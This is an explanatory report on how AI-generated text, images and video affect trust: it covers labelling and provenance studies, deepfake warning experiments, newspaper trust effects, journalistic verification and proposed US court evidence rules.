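In the model, able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs and cannot win by cutting their prices. Employers also have little other evidence of ability, since visible characteristics such as reputation on the site explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in it. Average wages fall by 5%, and most of the harm falls on workers who could previously show that they were good. Employers as a group are hardly affected, because lower wages roughly offset the lower ability of the people they hire.

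Each applicant may still gain from using AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site and found that access to its writing tool made letters more tailored and increased applicants' chances of hearing back from employers. Weaker writers' letters improved most. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's result, because a better letter helps the applicant who sends it, but employers learn to ignore letters when many applicants send better ones.

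The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the podcast *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make differences in skill harder to see in writing under some conditions and easier to see under others. If the most able workers also gained the most from AI, for example, a good letter could become a better guide to ability. On Freelancer.com, however, weaker writers improved more, which suggests that AI made letters there less informative.

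Suspicion of AI can also change how readers treat good writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters valued high-quality human-written letters more after learning that applicants were using language models. AI had improved weaker applicants' letters, but mainly in standard passages that mattered little, so it did not bring them more interviews. A preference for human writing rewards honest applicants only if recruiters can tell who wrote what. On Freelancer.com, employers could not see which applicants had used the writing tool, so they could mistake a carefully written letter for a generated one.

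## Labels and provenance records

Labels on AI-written cover letters would have helped employers on Freelancer.com, and many platforms and lawmakers favor labeling synthetic images, audio and video. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people. Platforms usually automatically label content made with their own AI tools (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*).

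Labels on misleading AI-generated images only modestly reduce belief in what the images imply. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which labels lowered this belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

*Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, compared two labels among 877 German Instagram users. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations with the label "AI-generated" and by 0.28 with "Misleading". The first label describes an image's origin and the second warns that it may deceive, so the similar results suggest that people treat either one as a general reason for caution.

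### Warnings about a specific deepfake

Many viewers who know that a video is fake still treat it as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans read about a fictional local official and watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made an unedited version with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

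Before watching the video, some participants read a warning that it had been identified as a deepfake. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, and explained their answers. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

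| Video and warning | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, with the warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Unedited video, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Unedited video, with the (false) warning | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence, measured against the control video. That estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

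Some participants did not believe the warning, but the video also influenced people who agreed that it was a deepfake. Among them, 53.8%, 44.7% and 50% in the three experiments still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. The 44.7% figure includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

Participants also judged the video for themselves. In the first experiment, among those who read the warning and thought the video was fake, 62% cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 42% mentioned the warning. The false warning did not significantly increase belief that the unedited video was fake in the third experiment, but it did in the second, where it also led fewer people to cite the video as proof of guilt. A mistaken label can discredit genuine footage, as the bogus fact-check did in Hameleers and Marquart's Dutch experiment.

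### Fact checks and reputations

A fact check can lower belief in a deepfake without repairing the damage to its target. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021 for *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Some Americans watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and some Dutch participants watched one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Others watched genuine speeches.

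Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found deepfakes of politicians much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. A point-by-point fact check right after the video further reduced belief in the video but did not reverse the harm to the politician's reputation. The harm was greatest among people who had supported the politician, and had largely faded by the end of the week.

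Fact checks worked much better in an experiment with 2,085 people reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025). Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but a journalistic fact check substantially reduced or eliminated the damage. The politician was fictitious, according to *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025). Participants therefore had no earlier feelings about the politician, which may have made it easier to return to a neutral opinion. The wording of the fact checks may also have mattered, so the two experiments do not show whether fact checks usually repair reputations.

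### Why a known fake still has influence

One explanation is that people only partly believe a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky counted answers from "maybe yes" upward as belief, both for guilt and for fakery. Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Carter is guilty, and is 70% sure that the video is fake. A fake video would leave the chance of guilt at 50%, while a genuine one would show Carter confessing and make guilt almost certain. The viewer should therefore put the chance of guilt at about 65% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100%), so "maybe yes" is a reasonable answer to both questions. This reasoning cannot justify the answers of people who were certain that the video was fake.

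The fictional setting may also have inflated the effect. Carter did not exist, so even the unedited video was acted, and participants had to imagine that one confession was real and another was fake. People who watch a crime film readily call a character guilty although they know an actor is playing the part. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered this way, though nobody's written explanation suggested confusion about the set-up. The experiments with Pelosi and Buma avoid this problem because both are real politicians.

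Another explanation comes from psychologists' source-monitoring framework, which holds that people build memories from many sources, including pictures, and can forget where a memory came from. Someone might remember a politician's supposed remark but forget that it came from a fake. Such forgetting cannot explain Clark and Lewandowsky's results, because participants answered right after watching. It also fits poorly with the harm to Pelosi and Buma, which faded over the week, because forgetting the source should have prolonged the harm. But Weikmann and colleagues point out that false visual evidence may also make an event seem more plausible, which could influence people immediately.

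A 2023 experiment suggests that credibility and influence are partly separate. Researchers showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post contained an authentic video, and the other three used different techniques to suggest that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees.

Participants found the deepfake the least credible, rating it about 2.7 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.8 for the authentic video. (The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake, but its other statistics imply 2.73.) Even so, people who saw the deepfake agreed more that von der Leyen favored Christian refugees (4.0 versus 3.5) and rated her integrity lower (3.5 versus 4.1). An average of 4.0 is the middle of the scale, so the deepfake left people undecided rather than convinced. It had no significant effect on agreement with three other false statements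 about the EU.

For written arguments, an AI label may have no effect on persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Of the participants who were told that an AI model or a human expert had written the message, 92% believed the label, but neither label significantly changed how persuasive the message was. This can be reasonable, because the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a video of a confession is evidence only if the confession took place.

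### True claims with AI images

People can also doubt a true claim because the picture beside it has an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI images, and one saw labels with some mistakes. The following shares of posts that people judged true are rough estimates from the published coefficients, with the two labelled groups combined.

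| Post | No labels shown | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 14% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

Labels slightly reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also reduced belief in true claims with AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. These three differences were statistically significant. Participants used the label as a clue to whether the claim was true, and their ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

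In this experiment, AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often, so the label did not indicate whether a claim was true. The label might be a useful clue where AI images mostly accompany false claims. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they wrote new captions for some images. But those sites mostly cover false posts, so they are weak evidence of how often AI images illustrate true claims elsewhere.

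The increased belief in false claims beside human-made images is more worrying, because misleading captions on real media were still the most common technique in Chrysidis and colleagues' data from X. An AI label would not apply to these posts, and readers may find its absence reassuring.

Other experiments conflict on whether an AI label affects belief in the claim. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which labels changed people's beliefs about how a political image was made, but not about whether its content was true. A science-communication experiment with more than 400 people found that AI labels could make false posts more credible and correct ones less so, according to The Debrief. The results may differ partly because how people interpret a label depends on the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes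 an earlier experiment in which people trusted Airbnb profiles less for being AI-written only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

### Items without a label

If some AI images carry labels, people may assume that unlabeled images are authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Similarly, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

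Pawelczyk and colleagues tested directly whether labelling some images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the two label groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Participants in those groups rated the unlabelled images 1.9 points more authentic on a 100-point scale than the control group did, an increase about a fifth as large as the label's direct effect. The increase was 2.4 points for authentic photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. Only the increase for authentic photographs was statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

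*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, based on two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, however, found only limited effects beyond the labelled item. A small effect is consistent with all three studies.

Some extra trust in unlabelled items is correct, because removing the labelled fakes leaves a smaller share of fakes among the rest. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, half of all the images were authentic, compared with six of the nine unlabelled ones. Someone who knew this should have raised their confidence in an unlabelled image from 50% to 67%. The participants did not know the proportions, but an increase of about two points is hardly evidence of excessive trust.

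If a platform labels a share L of its fakes and never labels genuine items by mistake, then

odds that an unlabelled item is genuine = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × 1 ÷ (1 − L)

where p is the base rate of fakes. In a feed with 11% fakes, a viewer's confidence in an unlabelled item should rise from 89% to 94% if the platform labels half of them, but only to 90% if it labels a tenth. The danger is that viewers overestimate how many fakes carry labels. Uploaders who want to deceive are also the least likely to disclose AI, so the fakes that escape labelling may do more harm than those with labels.

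### Credits and labels on news photographs

Labels can only help readers who notice and remember them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* with 2,870 adults in the UK. Participants read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site. The picture was either the original photograph from the agency EPA or a closely matched image from the AI generator DALL·E. The photograph appeared with or without its credit, and the AI image with or without a label naming DALL·E. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter. The researchers waited until after that decision to ask whether the image was AI-generated.

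| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without credits or labels, participants could not tell the two pictures apart. With credits or labels, d′ was still only about 0.2, although the caption gave the answer and people spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Many had probably skipped or forgotten the caption. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the figures include people who were guessing.

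Demand for the newsletter barely changed, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 8 percentage points. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to ask for the newsletter than people who thought it was real, even when the picture was the genuine photograph.

Adena and colleagues conclude that readers' beliefs about whether the picture was AI-generated drive demand for the newsletter. But they randomized only the labels, not the beliefs, and readers who already disliked the site may have been quicker to suspect AI. In an analysis using only the random variation in labels, people whom the label led to think the image was AI-generated rated the site lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether their belief affected it. The label may also have lowered ratings in other ways, since at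 least one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article.

### How a provenance record works

A label usually depends on an uploader's honesty or a platform's ability to recognize AI-generated content, whereas a provenance record accompanies the file and contains some information that software can check. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the public knows them as Content Credentials.

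When a camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard saves a file, it creates a record that can include the tool, the author and the edits. The record also contains a hash, a short string of characters, calculated from the file, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture even slightly. A record copied onto another picture would therefore not match it. The device or program then signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognized issuer links the matching public key to the company or person responsible.

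To verify the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer on its trust list. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file carries a history of its edits. If the program doesn't support the standard, the old record may be lost or no longer match the picture.

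A valid record shows that the signer vouched for the stated origin and edits and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show that the caption describes the scene correctly. If someone posts a signed photograph of a flood in one country as a flood in another, the record is still valid, although a recorded date or place might expose the mistake. A forger could also photograph a synthetic image on a high-quality screen, and the result would carry a valid record as a camera photograph.

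How strongly a provenance record suggests that a photograph is genuine depends on how often forgers can obtain one for a fake. Suppose half of genuine photographs reach viewers with a valid camera record, and forgers obtain one for 1 in 200 fakes. A genuine photograph is then 100 times as likely as a fake to have a record. In a feed where 11% of photographs are fake, a valid record raises confidence that a photograph is genuine from 89% to 99.9%. If forgers obtained records for 1 in 10 fakes, the ratio would be 5 and confidence would reach only 98%.

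### Lost records and partial adoption

Provenance records are easy to lose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes C2PA data, and that platforms that do not support the standard may strip it when people share a file. An invisible watermark stores information in the pixels rather than in attached data, but the generator has to add it.

Because provenance records are easy to remove, they are much better at supporting genuine pictures than at exposing fakes. Someone who wants an AI image to pass as real can remove the record that identifies the generator. A photographer who wants a genuine picture to be believed has good reason to keep its record, and a forger without a trusted key cannot easily produce a matching one. However, unsigned genuine recordings lose credibility as signatures become common, as Darapaneni and colleagues' formula shows.

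In an April 2026 conference paper, Höltervennhoff and colleagues list Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn among the platforms that have adopted the standard, but note that most social media platforms still leave labelling largely to their users. Even on a platform that supports the standard, a picture may arrive without its record, because the camera, the editing program and every app that handled the file on the way must preserve it.

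### Whether people understand provenance records

Even an intact record can mislead people who misunderstand it. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes a study in which people saw social media posts with a provenance symbol in the top right corner of the picture, as C2PA's design guidance recommended. They could open a panel showing a chain of up to three records.

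Many participants asked for bolder colours to flag problematic content. The researchers advised against this because people did not yet clearly distinguish a trustworthy record from trustworthy content. A green symbol could make a false caption look verified, and a red one could make an honest picture look false if an app had damaged its record. The researchers suggested that early versions might leave out colour until people understood what the symbol meant.

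Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research on AI labels in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with content made by AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. A platform that wants a label to describe only how an image was made should therefore avoid those two words.

### Legal duties to disclose deepfakes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. The Act calls these users "deployers" and excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

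Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote that the EU AI Act's labelling rules were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to disclose deepfakes is separate from those rules, so it should now be in force.

Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden data in the file for all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its rules penalize removing a label or labelling human-made content as AI-generated. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted watermarking standards, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025.

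Clark and Lewandowsky argue that their results undermine the AI Act and other laws insofar as they rely on disclosure, and that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes. Their case is strongest for a deepfake of a real person confessing, which can do harm even with a prominent warning. It is weaker for satire and harmless synthetic media, where a label can prevent confusion without removing the content.

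## Reliance on news organisations, fact-checkers and courts

Most viewers cannot recognize a convincing fake by looking at it, and many fakes reach them without a label. They can still turn to those with better means of checking, such as newspapers, fact-checkers or, in legal disputes, judges. But learning how good fakes have become might make people distrust those institutions too.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

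Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this at Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up, to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 94% were subscribers.

Campante and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each person one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures, each with a real image and an AI-generated one, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither was AI-generated. The other asked which countries real pictures were taken in. In results presented in July 2026, people answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and 88% of the country questions.

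The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 6, average concern was about 5.7 after the AI quiz and 5.5 after the other quiz, so most people were already very worried. An index of trust in six news sources fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows trust in each source on a scale that runs up to 3.

| Source | Average after the country quiz | Change due to the AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
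|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

Trust in the newspaper and in social media fell by similar amounts, relative to how much people's answers varied. The quiz therefore did not make people noticeably more selective about which sources they said they trusted.

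However, among the roughly 6,000 people whose browsing the researchers could track, daily visits to the paper's site rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group. That is about one extra visit for every three readers. From the sixth day on, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The increase came from heavy readers, who already visited more than 11 times a day, while light readers did not visit more often.

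The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher in the AI-quiz group, or about a third fewer cancellations. The figures in the 2026 presentation imply that about 2.9% of that group had cancelled, compared with 4.1% of the other. In this sample, the difference amounts to fewer than 40 cancellations, and the margin of error puts it between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. The amount people said they were willing to pay did not change.

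A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. The quiz may therefore have changed how people felt only briefly, even if it kept some of them from cancelling.

### How a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante told a reporter that if trustworthiness becomes scarce, it becomes valuable, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. The researchers turned this idea into a model in which readers want accurate reports. Each outlet's reports scatter around the truth, and demand for the outlet falls as their variance grows. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet keeps some of the fakes out, so its variance grows by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

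Suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1 and a social media feed has a variance of 4, and a reader divides their attention in proportion to 1 ÷ variance. The table shows what happens if AI fakes add 4 to the feed's variance.

| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper keeps out no fakes (α = 1) | 5 | 8 | 62% |
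| Newspaper keeps out three-quarters (α = 0.25) | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Newspaper keeps out nine-tenths (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than before, so readers should trust it less. But they should rely on it more, because the feed has become so much worse. In this example, the newspaper gains only if it keeps out more than three-quarters of the added error. In extensions of the model, trustworthy outlets can also charge higher prices, and outlets generally invest more in checking as misinformation grows.

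The results fit the model but test little of it. The experiment did not vary how well the newspaper checked its material. It tracked visits only to Süddeutsche Zeitung, so worried readers may have read more news everywhere, whereas the model predicts a shift from less reliable sources to more reliable ones. The researchers did not observe anyone using the newspaper to check a doubtful picture, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. The experiment also did not measure whether readers' beliefs became more accurate.

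The choice of readers also limits the findings. They gave the paper almost the highest possible trust rating, about half were 60 or older, and nearly all were already paying for it. Süddeutsche Zeitung is a centre-left paper with a strong reputation, and the experiment cannot show whether someone who dislikes such papers would turn to one after failing the same quiz. The researchers, one of whom works at the paper, valued the result at about €456,000 a year in subscription revenue, so the paper has a commercial interest in it.

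*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that the same team started in September 2025 with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. One group received an article that taught them to recognize deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article and a third received nothing. The experiment could show whether teaching people to detect fakes has the same effect as a quiz that mostly shows them they can't, but again only among existing subscribers.

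### Whom people say they consult

Surveys cover a much wider public, but they record what people say they do. For the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, researchers asked people in many countries in 2025 where they would go to check something important online that they suspected was false. Respondents could name several sources. A trusted news source was the most common answer, at 38%, while fact-checking websites came fourth at 25% and AI chatbots last at 9%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

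Search engines and official sources, such as government websites, were also among the leading answers. The share who would rely on news publishers rises to 43% when it includes people who use a search engine or social media to find a news organisation's report. Another 13% did not know what they would do.

The answers varied widely by country. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is fairly high, about half of respondents would turn to news sources. In France, Italy and Spain, both trust and the share who would turn to news were lower. Within countries, people who trusted most news were also more likely to use it for checking. Loyal subscribers to Süddeutsche Zeitung are therefore among the people most likely to check doubtful information in a newspaper.

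People on the political right were less likely than others to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia. American partisans may also disagree about which news organisation can settle a dispute, because many people use Fox News but many in the centre and on the left distrust it.

The gap was even larger between people who could place themselves politically and the 20% who could not. People in the second group were much less likely to name news, official sources or fact-checkers, and 29% of them did not know how they would check something. People with little formal education also named these sources less often. So the people who may most need help judging a recording are among the least likely to seek it from an institution.

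The Reuters Institute warns that people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check information. Asking people what they would do when they decide to check also misses the many times when nothing makes them suspicious.

Chatbots may become more important for checking, since younger people were more likely to mention them in 2025. The share of people using them for news rose from 7% to 10% by 2026, according to *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. Worldwide, 20% of people trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trusted news overall. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbots' answers. About 44% of chatbot users who click through to a source do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

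### How journalists verify footage

A news organisation deserves more trust than a casual viewer only if it does work that the viewer cannot do. Journalists who verify a bystander's video try to establish who filmed it, where and when, and whether anyone else recorded the same event.

Journalists look for a video's source by searching for the account that first posted it and checking what else that account has posted, as GIJN explains. They may then ask the person who filmed it for the original file and other footage from the same day. They also slow the video down and examine single frames and the sound. They compare buildings, road signs and hills with maps and satellite images to establish the location. Shadows, weather and clocks can help establish the time.

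Independent footage of the same event is often the most valuable check, because a forger would need to make several videos agree. But checking footage doesn't replace ordinary reporting. In Innovation Media's *Visual Investigations*, Malachy Browne of The New York Times describes combining time stamps, clips, satellite images and photographs with interviews, research and requests for data.

Generative AI weakens some of these checks more than others. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* points out that AI can imitate authentic scenes and locations. Suppose 90% of genuine clips match the place they are supposed to show. If 3% of fakes also match, a match multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 30. If forgers use photographs of the place to raise that share to 45%, a match only doubles the odds. Finding the person who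 filmed the clip still helps, because a forger cannot generate a witness with a known history who will answer questions.

Confirming that a video is genuine also cannot settle what it means. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City in October 2023, bystanders' videos showed the fire and the damage but not who was responsible, as Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* recounts. News organisations studied the same footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press later amended its investigation, and The New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

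### Why verification is becoming more expensive

The material journalists need is getting harder to obtain. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes Columbia Journalism Review's interviews with investigators. One of them, Alison Killing of the Financial Times, said there is far less open footage from Iran and Gaza than there was from Syria and Ukraine. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East.

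Losing independent footage can reverse a conclusion. In the bribery example, three independent videos made an unlikely bribe probable, but a single video did not. Investigators with only one video must find other evidence, such as witnesses, which takes more time and may be dangerous in a war.

Partial fakes take more work to verify. The verification expert Henk van Ess describes images that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The place, weather and time may check out, so an investigator has to examine the detail that the forger changed. Van Ess thinks investigators who rely only on detectors or only on traditional detective work will probably fail. He told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that "60 to 70% of visual forensics is human, not tech", so cheaper software would reduce only part of the cost of verification.

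Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at The Guardian, said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. Meanwhile, some newsrooms are cutting back, and the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit.

Even Hany Farid, a specialist who co-wrote Barrington and colleagues' study of voice clones, says he no longer trusts his own eyes, according to KGOU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). He also agreed with a student who told him that making deepfakes was cheap and fast while detecting them was costly and difficult, according to a New York Times article quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026).

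Farid also estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). That is far above the 11% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. The two figures may be based on different definitions of "fake", but people who assumed that half of an ordinary feed was fake could reject much genuine material.

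Because checking is expensive, newsrooms can examine only a small share of what circulates. A published verdict can be strong evidence, but readers can infer little from the lack of one, since newsrooms may never have checked the item.

### Where trusted institutions are weak

Readers who distrust their local press may be right to do so. In a Reuters Institute survey covering 26 countries, 70% of respondents said that media owners had undue influence on the news, and 70% said the same of governments and politicians, according to GIJN. If those owners and politicians decide which recordings a newspaper may call genuine, the newspaper is almost as likely to call a fake recording genuine as a real one, and calibrated readers should give its verdict little weight.

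In Campante and colleagues' model, such a newspaper is one that keeps out few fakes. In the example with α = 1, its share of attention falls from 80% to 62%. The gain in Munich is therefore no reason to expect that synthetic media will help news organisations everywhere. Synthetic media may help those with good checks and a public that knows about them, and hurt the rest.

People who have no institution they trust must rely on someone else. In the 2025 survey, those who could not place themselves politically were still relatively willing to consult people they knew, their social media network or other users' comments. Friends may know things that a distant newsroom doesn't, but they often see the same posts, so their agreement may not be independent. People who judge a recording by its source and their own politics, as the Sudanese commenters did, may recognise a false denial, but they may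 equally accept a fake from someone they like.

Official sources are a poor substitute for independent ones when the government is a party to the dispute. CBS News reported that a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. President Trump initially suggested that the missile might have belonged to another country, while Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Each government had a reason to mislead, so the public needed someone independent to examine the footage.

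### How US courts decide whether a recording is authentic

Unlike newspapers, courts can order someone to hand over a phone or an original file, make witnesses answer questions under oath and punish people who submit fakes. Courts must also reach a decision, whereas a newspaper can leave a doubtful video unpublished.

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to show that it is what they say it is (Esquire Solutions, *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence*). This standard is low. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic, and testimony from someone with knowledge of it usually suffices (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). The jury then decides how much to believe the item.

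Relying on witnesses to authenticate recordings in court suited a time when few litigants could make a convincing fake. A witness at a meeting could say that a recording matched what happened, and a relative could identify a voice. Either can now be sincere but wrong, because listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one.

Lawyers distinguish such disputes from those over acknowledged AI evidence, where everyone knows a computer produced the item and the question is whether it is reliable. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* describes reference cards that the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute created to guide judges through disputes over AI evidence.

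### Fabricated exhibits and false claims of fakery

In 2025 a state court in Alameda County, California, rejected an AI-generated video of a witness and penalised the plaintiffs for submitting it. The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, who were representing themselves, had offered deepfakes of a real person as genuine testimony. According to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved, that the footage had strange cuts and that the witness's mannerisms seemed to repeat.

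The judge caught this fake because it was poorly made. A better video of the same witness might have gone undetected unless someone questioned her or examined the file. Tan and colleagues cite the case as an early example of a wider problem, and participants in their experiment often misjudged photographs like those that litigants submit.

In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that the government later dismissed the case without explanation, and that the truth emerged in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

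The second danger, according to a speaker quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, is that litigants will falsely call genuine evidence a deepfake. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, were authentic, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called this deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. At the 2022 trial of Guy Reffitt, who joined the attack on the US Capitol, the jury convicted him even though the defence suggested that AI might have altered the video evidence.

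Both attempts failed, but well-publicized failures are weak evidence of how often the tactic works. A litigant who cannot afford a forensic expert might accept a worse settlement rather than defend a genuine recording.

Open disputes in court over deepfakes still seem rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in early 2026 and received 931 replies. Only 15 judges, fewer than 2%, had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. That count leaves out any fakes that nobody questioned. Only 45% of the judges surveyed replied, and the survey did not cover state courts, where the California case arose.

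### The draft rule on deepfakes

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for items that a party claims were fabricated with generative AI. Under the September 2026 draft, the challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item was fabricated. If they did, whoever offered the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

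The second step is stricter than the present test because the judge must actually conclude that the item is probably genuine. According to a draft note to the rule, testimony from a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough, since a good fake can fool someone who was there. The other side could still challenge an admitted item before the jury.

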